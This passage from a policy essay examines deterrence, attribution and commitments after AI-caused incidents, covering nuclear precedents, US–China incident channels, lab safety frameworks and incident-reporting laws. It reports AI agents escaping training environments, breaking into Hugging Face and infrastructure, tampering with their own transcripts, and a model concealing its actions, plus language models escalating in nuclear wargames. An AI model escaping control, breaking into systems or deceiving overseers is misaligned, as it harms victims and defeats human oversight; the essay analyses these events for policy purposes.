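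A penalty of £500,000 would also cost the careful operator an average of £20,000 a year for accidents it had tried to prevent. If investigators can tell after an accident whether the control was in place, and penalise only operators without it, £250,000 is enough and careful operators pay nothing. An annual inspection that finds half of all missing controls would need a penalty of only £40,000, and it would work even if investigators could never trace a break-in. Where attribution is poor, checking precautions is a better way to deter carelessness than threatening the apparent culprit, although someone has to know which precautions to check. Raising penalties to make up for culprits who escape, a standard idea in the law of damages, cannot replace such checks if the evidence often points to the wrong company.

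Two other assumptions fit AI-caused incidents badly. First, the defenders in these models know how often each attacker strikes, or can work it out. Nobody has reliable figures for how often each developer's agents escape, so nobody can calculate whether a signal naming a particular company is right 57% or 40% of the time, and a rule that requires 50% certainty would in practice depend on someone's guess at that number.

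Second, in the model, the quality of the evidence does not depend on the threat. But if OpenAI had expected a year-long ban, it would have had a reason to keep quiet about the credentials it found. Ramakrishnan similarly fears that lawsuits discourage disclosure. Baliga and colleagues suggest extending their model so that suspects can communicate with the defender before it retaliates, and they expect each suspect to send only messages that reduce its own risk. A response to accidents that is fixed in advance therefore needs a substantially lower penalty for companies that report themselves.

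If a threat deters every deliberate attacker, nobody has to carry it out unless there is a false alarm. But accidents continue even when every company is careful, so an automatic response to them would keep penalizing companies that had done nothing wrong. Such a response should therefore be easy to reverse. Suspending an agent's access for a day while two companies compare their logs would qualify, but a year-long ban would not.

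## Past and simulated crises

Governments have rarely, if ever, fixed a harsh response so firmly that nobody could withhold it. Some have taken steps in that direction by letting machines determine whether an attack was under way or by publicly announcing how they would respond to one. The best-documented cases come from nuclear strategy and air defence.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

In the early 1980s Soviet planners feared that American missiles could kill the leadership in Moscow before anyone ordered retaliation. They built a system called Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 and which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". The journalist David Hoffman reconstructed its workings in *The Dead Hand* (2009), partly from interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command systems:

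1. In a crisis, the leadership would switch the system on.
2. Sensors would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, radiation and shocks in the ground.
3. The system would check whether the communication links to the leadership still worked. If they did, it would do nothing.
4. If the links were dead, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker.
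5. The officers would fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the remaining missiles.

Machines would therefore have detected the attack and transferred the authority, but people had to switch the system on and carry out the launch. According to Hoffman, the Soviet Union also considered a version without the officers and rejected it. Nobody knows whether officers who had lost contact with Moscow would have refused to fire.

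The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, which makes little sense if the aim was to frighten the United States. Yarynich argued that Perimeter restrained the Soviet leaders themselves. A leader who hears that missiles are on their way has minutes to decide, and if he waits and the warning is right, he may lose the ability to retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, he could wait and still expect retaliation if the warning proved right. Acting on a warning was dangerous because it could be false. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five.

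If Yarynich was right, Perimeter, a response prepared in advance, gave people more time to check the evidence. It could do this because its trigger combined several independent signs, including explosions on Soviet soil and silence from Moscow, which a faulty satellite could not produce. But the sensors could not identify who had caused an explosion, so an attack by a third country might have led to retaliation against the United States. Perimeter was also never tested by a real attack, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from a few former insiders.

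### The loss of a British aircraft in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, classifies them and recommends which to shoot at. It can also fire without further approval, but in this case the battery's crew decided to fire.

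The British board of inquiry published its findings in 2004. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. Its criteria for such missiles were much broader than the threat from Iraq required, and the Tornado's descent met them. The device that should have identified the aircraft as friendly was probably not working. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew lacked the fuller picture that other units had. They believed the missile was heading for them and had about a minute to act.

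The crew could in principle have held fire, but their approval was not an independent check. Nearly everything they knew came from the system they were supposed to be checking, and the army had trained them to trust it.

Part of the problem was the number of friendly aircraft. A 2005 review by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights, while Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi missiles and Iraq's air force stayed on the ground. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so roughly three alarms in ten would have been wrong. A low error rate could also produce a large share of false alarms for companies that set up automatic responses to AI-caused incidents, because most of the agents that visit a website are harmless.

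The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired at the radar. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed its pilot. The F-16 case is a small example of escalation by mistake. It went no further because both sides answered to the same commanders, whereas two rival states have no shared authority that can explain the error to both.

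### Whether the public punishes empty threats

Leaders more often try to commit themselves through public statements than through automatic systems. In Fearon's model, a public threat is credible because voters will punish a leader who fails to carry it out. Researchers dispute whether voters do this.

The best evidence that people disapprove of leaders who fail to carry out their threats comes from survey experiments. In 2007 the political scientist Michael Tomz asked more than 1,000 American adults about an imaginary crisis in which one country invades another. Some read that the president stayed out, and others read that he threatened to use force against the invader and then did nothing. Disapproval of the president was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group, although the outcome was the same. Many of those who disapproved were worried about the country's reputation.

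Historians and other political scientists have had trouble finding the effect in real crises. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders seldom make threats clear enough to commit themselves, and that the public cares more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. They added that authoritarian opponents often don't understand, or don't believe, that a democratic leader has committed herself. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers in 2012 and found little sign that audience costs decided any of them.

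Defenders of the theory reply that the historical record is biased. If leaders fear being punished for empty threats, they will avoid making them, so the punishment will rarely appear in the archives even if fear of it shapes their decisions. This plausibly explains the missing punishments, but it is a weaker answer to Trachtenberg, who also looked for signs that leaders and their opponents had taken the risk of punishment into account. Most likely, voters do dislike empty threats, and leaders mostly leave themselves a way to back down. Barack Obama warned Syria in 2012 that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". After a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, he asked Congress to approve a strike and then accepted a deal under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons.

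In a 2012 experiment, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that voters punished a president much less for backing down if he explained that new information had changed his mind. For incidents with a doubtful culprit, this finding matters more than the size of the penalty for backing down. A leader who had threatened retaliation for a cyberattack could therefore probably withdraw the threat if investigators traced the attack to somebody else. This makes a public threat safer than an automatic response when the first accusation is wrong. It also makes the threat less binding, since a leader who wants to back down can look for new information to justify doing so.

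### Language models in nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of two nuclear powers in invented crises. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models moved at the same time. Each assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model learned that the change was unintended. Its opponent saw the action and had to guess whether it was deliberate, as a government would if another country's AI agents broke into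 its systems.

Threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to comply. When both sides had a record of doing what they announced, conflict sped up. No model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. The largest-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Taken at face value, these results count against Schelling's idea that credible commitments prevent wars.

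There are good reasons not to take these simulations at face value as a guide to how governments would behave. The models had no cities to lose, no allies or generals to persuade and no voters to face. Every game had to end with a winner, whereas the Cuban Missile Crisis ended in a bargain. Small changes in the setup also had large effects. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three games with a deadline. In an earlier study that Payne mentions, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US–China crisis to language models and national security experts and found the models significantly more aggressive. Payne considers such simulations useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning.

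The results therefore show only how three models played a particular game. They would matter directly if a government let such models choose its responses or relied heavily on their advice in a crisis. An official who asked one of them whether to back down would be consulting a model that never chose to do so in 21 games.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, applies deterrence to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. The first state to build it could dominate its rivals, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. The paper argues that rivals would find both outcomes intolerable and would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and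 that since every state can foresee this, none gains by racing ahead. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the great powers.

The responses form an escalation ladder. A state would begin by spying on the rival project, then try covert sabotage, for example by having an insider corrupt the training process. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then bomb the data centres. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make this ladder clear to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a general war. They also want data centres built far from cities.

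The proposal's weakest point is its trigger, because AI research advances gradually and mostly out of sight, whereas a nuclear strike on a city is unmistakable. Rivals that wait until superintelligence exists are too late to stop it, but if they act much earlier, they may bomb a data centre that was training an ordinary commercial model. Critics at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of the early work on nuclear strategy, doubt that states could judge a rival's progress well enough for the threat to be stable.

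Hendrycks has replied that states could agree on an earlier and more visible trigger, namely a project that hands AI research over to AI systems with almost no human involvement. He adds that nuclear deterrence also survived with vague thresholds. The earlier trigger is an improvement because large-scale automated research needs a lot of computing power, which is hard to hide. But spies would still have to find out what the computers were doing, and a laboratory can hand over its research gradually. Vague thresholds were also less dangerous in the Cold War, when neither side had to attack the other's territory to keep the balance.

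The other main objection is that sabotage could start the war it is supposed to prevent. A government whose data centre has just exploded may not believe that its rival meant to stop there. Supporters reply that the early steps of escalation are mild and easy to deny. But a threat has to be visible to deter anyone, and covert sabotage may not be. A laboratory whose training run keeps failing might blame faulty equipment, as Iran's engineers did with Stuxnet, or the wrong country.

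MAIM also makes accidents more dangerous. If every great power expects its rivals to break into its data centres, a break-in by escaped AI agents will look like the first stage of a planned attack.

### When a company's agents look like a state attack

Suppose an American laboratory is testing AI agents that escape, as OpenAI's did in July, and then break into the control systems of a Chinese electricity company. They go through other people's computers and use real employees' passwords. Chinese investigators see a skilled intrusion into a network that an enemy would want to disable in a war. The American government knows nothing about it, because the laboratory has not noticed. If Chinese officials call Washington and receive a sincere denial, they will probably think it is a lie.

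OpenAI's agent in Australia's Medicare portal did not cause such a crisis, but Australia is an American ally. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who argued in November that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government could convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. He considered a hotline a step in the right direction.

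The United States had proposed an AI incident alert system to China two months earlier. On 20 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described it as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Associated Press' *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that week, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The Chinese side confirmed both in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which has one sentence on the channel. The American account was hardly longer, and the White House did not specify what would count as an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

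American officials also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue with other countries must not drift towards global governance of AI. This makes a joint body with the power to investigate incidents unlikely.

In November, Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). His wording suggests that the channel was not yet operating.

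### What the Shenzhen meeting settled

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication about the risks of AI and for AI to remain under human control. The account does not mention the incident channel. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

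The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent was more specific about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. This goes further than Joe Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement could stop a machine from answering an apparent attack by itself, but human involvement did not stop the Patriot crew from shooting down the Tornado. The agreement also would not prevent the break-in, because a company testing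 its agents is not conducting a military operation.

The published accounts leave the most important details of the channel open, including what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment manager who spoke to AFP before the meeting, asked whether the term covered a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Bessent referred to national security and serious incidents, which would cover a break-in at a power company but perhaps not an escape that had done no known damage. A narrow definition would keep out trivial messages, but it would also delay some useful warnings, because a laboratory may know that its agents have escaped before anyone knows where they went.

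Wu also asked who would staff each end of the channel. Neither government has publicly named an office, and a call may go unanswered. China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Even if somebody answers promptly, officials can share only what they know, and for nine days after the Hugging Face break-in they would have had nothing useful to share. The channel therefore depends on companies telling their own governments about incidents quickly.

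Verification is the hardest problem, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. The claim alone therefore proves little, like the claims of strength that Welburn and colleagues modelled. In October 2016 the United States used a channel originally built for nuclear risks to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Russia received the message but continued to deny any involvement.

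The American side could offer stronger evidence than a statement. It could list the servers and stolen passwords the agents had used, which would help Chinese engineers remove the agents. It could also have the laboratory shut the agents down at a stated time, so the engineers could watch the intrusion stop. Both steps would show that the notice came from whoever controlled the agents, but not that the intrusion was unintended, because a deliberate attacker could do the same.

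The best evidence of an accident would be the laboratory's own records, including the agents' written reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues used to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Chinese officials would have to believe that nobody had forged or edited these records, and the United States would have to show a rival how its most capable models break into computers. Neither government has announced any arrangement for exchanging such records.

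## What companies and governments have committed to do after an incident

Companies have published very little about what they will do after one of their AI systems harms somebody. Their most detailed promises apply earlier, when a model becomes able to cause a certain kind of harm. The newest laws mostly require a report. Five questions help compare these commitments: what the trigger is, what response follows, who decides that the trigger has occurred, whether whoever made the commitment can withdraw it, and what happened when it was tested in a real case.

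### If-then commitments

The usual form is an if-then commitment, which pairs a condition with a response. Anthropic introduced it in September 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy. For example, if a model could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic had to install filters to block dangerous requests and answers, and protect the model better against theft. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), and this set was ASL-3. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the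 research organisation GovAI.

When a company ties its commitments to capability tests, it can act before anyone is harmed, but an incident alone triggers nothing. Cyber operations were never a formal category in Anthropic's policy, and the current version no longer mentions them, so the three break-ins by its model triggered no response under the policy.

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards without being certain that its newest model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) calls this uncertainty a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. Slower laboratory trials finish only after more powerful models have appeared. Anthropic therefore kept its promise to add safeguards in a doubtful case, at a cost it considers reasonable.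 It never had to act on its promise to pause, because the safeguards were ready.

### How Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of the policy, without the pledge. It explained that its ambiguous test results had not persuaded other companies or governments to act, and that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It added that one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. RAND, for instance, considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

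Williams and Freund also report that declaring a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to stop, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Any if-then commitment has this weakness if the party bound by it also decides whether the condition has been met. Requiring a more drastic response makes the commitment look firmer but makes the company less likely to find that the condition has been met.

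The pledge was always weaker than it looked. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this whenever another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had made a commitment it couldn't back out of.

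One critic, commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold it to account. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless.

Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. That is a fair defence of version 3.0, but it does not excuse the company for letting people rely on the old pledge for more than two years.

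They also describe a change of default that may matter more than the pledge. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will adopt stricter ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Two laboratories that both follow the old rule stay strict until one gives way, but under the new rule each may wait for the other, even though both would prefer that everyone was strict.

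Anthropic's remaining unconditional promises are to keep its ASL-3 protections and to publish a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months. It now describes its plans for stronger safeguards as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets.

### Which of OpenAI's pauses followed a written rule

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, roughly, it can find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Under the April 2025 version, if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

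On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached Critical, and it stopped any work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the new safeguards: the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra. Only the second corresponds to a trigger in the framework, which does not include break-ins. The August measures therefore followed a written rule in part, and OpenAI has not said how much of the pause each reason explains.

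OpenAI was changing the rule at the same time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began to rewrite the framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold, and that its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers with restrictions on its cyber abilities. The release is compatible with the framework if the new safeguards were adequate, but OpenAI judged both the model and the safeguards.

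No written rule triggered OpenAI's September halt. On 20 September, a model in training gained limited internet access through a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses. OpenAI says it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Nothing in its April 2025 framework called for a halt after such an escape, and OpenAI set the condition for restarting only after the incident had happened.

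Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Sanger (2026), the model had shown high levels of what OpenAI calls deception, covering up its own actions. Sanger writes that OpenAI ended work on the model, whereas OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes holding back such models until they meet the company's safety standards. The framework doesn't set High and Critical thresholds for deception, so this decision too looks like a judgment about one case.

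OpenAI deserves some credit for these decisions, because it gave up training time and a product launch when no published rule clearly required it to. But nobody outside the company could have predicted what would cause a pause or how long it would last, so the prospect of a pause gave staff little reason to be more careful beforehand.

Since November, OpenAI has had one response fixed in advance. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also order a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds and does not rely on each research team's own software.

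This avoids most of the dangers of an automatic response because the company is stopping its own system. It does not have to identify a culprit, and a false alarm wastes only some computing time. In July the agents reached the internet three days before the first leak from Hugging Face, so an automatic stop would probably have prevented the intrusion if monitoring had detected them. However, OpenAI can change or remove the mechanism at any time.

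### Calls for shared triggers

A lab that stops alone may lose customers and staff to one that continues. In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) proposes that policies such as the Preparedness Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy become "widely mandated safety bars", which developers would have to meet before continuing. Auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them, though he does not say where the bars should be set. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he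 hopes for voluntary slowdowns until shared bars exist.

Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The law firm Holland & Knight summarises its three steps:

1. Independent evaluators would work inside the laboratories, with access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits. A model that showed a certain capability might, for example, have to pass certain tests before work on it continued.
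3. Democratic and authoritarian governments would agree on limits and inspect one another's compliance.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the third step could include a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei considers harder to negotiate than a ban on AI-made biological weapons.

Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would follow. The second step has only been proposed, and by early December the laboratories had announced no shared trigger. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary produced with AI assistance, describes an OpenAI post that calls for common thresholds. The first threshold would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the threshold or how to pass the check, so no company could yet tell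 whether it had met the condition.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of oversight: controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

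The Accord has no trigger comparable to a capability threshold. The controls operate continuously, and the company must fix any problems they reveal. As the two law firms describe it, the Accord does not require a signatory to pause, pay compensation or inform the public after an incident. Sanger reports that the companies also agreed to embed outside experts who can raise the alarm, which would be Amodei's first step. The law firms mention only outside auditors, who may see much less of the daily work.

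The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, so each company can withdraw. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Sanger compares it to the voluntary pledges that Joe Biden obtained from many of the same companies in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped write those pledges, says officials knew at the time that pledges would not be enough, which is why Biden followed them with an executive order. Trump later overrode that order. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering giving the Accord legal force.

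No deadline under the Accord has passed. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the January date.

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. If a company tells customers it follows the Accord but doesn't, it may be deceiving them. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, is investigating several AI companies over possible deception, and Florida's and California's lawsuits against OpenAI rely partly on similar claims. Companies can reduce this risk by promising only to try to do something, so penalties for broken promises may encourage companies to make vaguer promises.

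### Penalties and deadlines fixed by statute

Companies cannot withdraw from legal requirements such as California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

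The law defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face intrusion met neither condition. A third category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The agents' tampering with their transcripts might fit, but OpenAI could argue that the tampering did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

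SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but a developer can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, so the law does not necessarily enforce everything in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

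New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines. Providers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far more than the American penalties.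 The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

These penalties are mostly for failing to report or for poor safeguards, and they do not compensate the victim. They work fairly well when it is unclear whose model was involved, because a developer has to report what it knows about its own model without being accused first. But the European deadlines start only when the provider learns that its model was involved, so even under the five-day rule, OpenAI would not have had to do anything until it recognised its own agents on 20 July.

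### Why competitors may not agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, as illegal without examining their effects. They judge most others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight warns that a joint promise to develop AI more slowly could count as a limit on output, in which case a good safety reason would probably not make it legal.

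A society of engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that such competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, saying that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

Whether a commitment raises antitrust problems depends on its form. A laboratory can pause or let evaluators in on its own without an antitrust problem. Laboratories can also usually share technical warnings about attacks, under guidance that federal agencies issued in 2014. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this guidance does not necessarily cover the pace of development or release dates. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the same difficulty in June, after Anthropic had suggested a coordinated pause. If Congress wrote the trigger for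 a pause into law, companies could stop together without making an agreement.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Amodei's essay asked for a narrower waiver, covering certain safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson suspects that combining regulation with an exemption would protect established companies from newcomers. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division thinks existing law leaves room for safety work and has offered to meet with any lab that has a concern.

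Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and argue that a coordinated slowdown would give customers less for their money. They say in their complaint that antitrust law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they do not object to companies slowing down individually. Their main evidence is the letter from July and the fact that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei on the day he published his essay.

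Public agreement with an essay may not amount to a contract or conspiracy. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough without facts suggesting they agreed on it. The AI antitrust class action has not reached that question. SpaceX's AI business tried to invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and in November a judge refused to separate the business from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

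Promising "We will pause if you do" would best address companies' fear of falling behind, but an antitrust plaintiff could present it as an offer to restrain trade. Because a successful plaintiff can recover three times its losses, even a weak suit may discourage companies from adopting shared triggers.

### The commitments compared

| Commitment | Trigger | Response | Who decides | Can the maker revoke it? | What happened |
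|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause pledge | A model outgrows the available safeguards | Pause in training and release | Anthropic | Yes | It never came up, and Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | A model reaches a dangerous capability | Halt until OpenAI specifies safeguards | OpenAI's leaders | Yes | Partial pause in August 2026, limited release in September |
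| OpenAI's September halt | None fixed beforehand | 11 days without training or evaluation of the most capable models | OpenAI | No prior promise to revoke | OpenAI decided on it after an escape |
| OpenAI's automatic stop | Monitoring detects internet access | Work stops | Software | Yes | No published case |
| White House Accord | None; controls run continuously | The company fixes the problem | The company, with an auditor and a board committee | Yes | First deadline is 31 December 2026 |
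| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days or 24 hours; up to $1 million per violation | The developer first, then the attorney general and courts | No | The July intrusion probably fell outside most of the definition |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | Report within 72 hours; up to $1 million, then $3 million | The developer first, then the state and courts | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
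| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Report within 2 to 15 days under the code; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | The provider first, then the Commission | No, but the code is voluntary | No fine reported |

### Incidents that did not happen

Nobody can say how often these promises have prevented an incident, because a prevented incident usually leaves no record. Anthropic says its policy led it to build better filters against weapons-related requests. This is believable, since the company built them before it was sure it needed them, but nobody knows whether anyone would have used its models to make a weapon if the filters had not been there. The break-ins of 2026 do not prove that the frameworks were useless, because more might have happened without them.

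OpenAI could publish how often its automatic stop has fired, how many of those stops were false alarms, and how far the model had got each time. From 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the incidents that developers report under SB 53, but under the current definition of an incident, the summary would leave out most escapes that injured nobody.

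## Where the comparison between companies and states fails

Economists and political scientists developed deterrence theory mainly for hostile states. Such states have no authority above them, usually still exist when it is time to punish them, and want to retaliate if attacked. AI companies are unlike states in all three respects, and they also employ people whose interests differ from the company's.

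### Punishment without the victim

There is no world police force to punish a state that attacks another, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states accept its authority. The victim has to punish the attacker itself, so deterrence between states depends on whether potential attackers believe the victim will retaliate.

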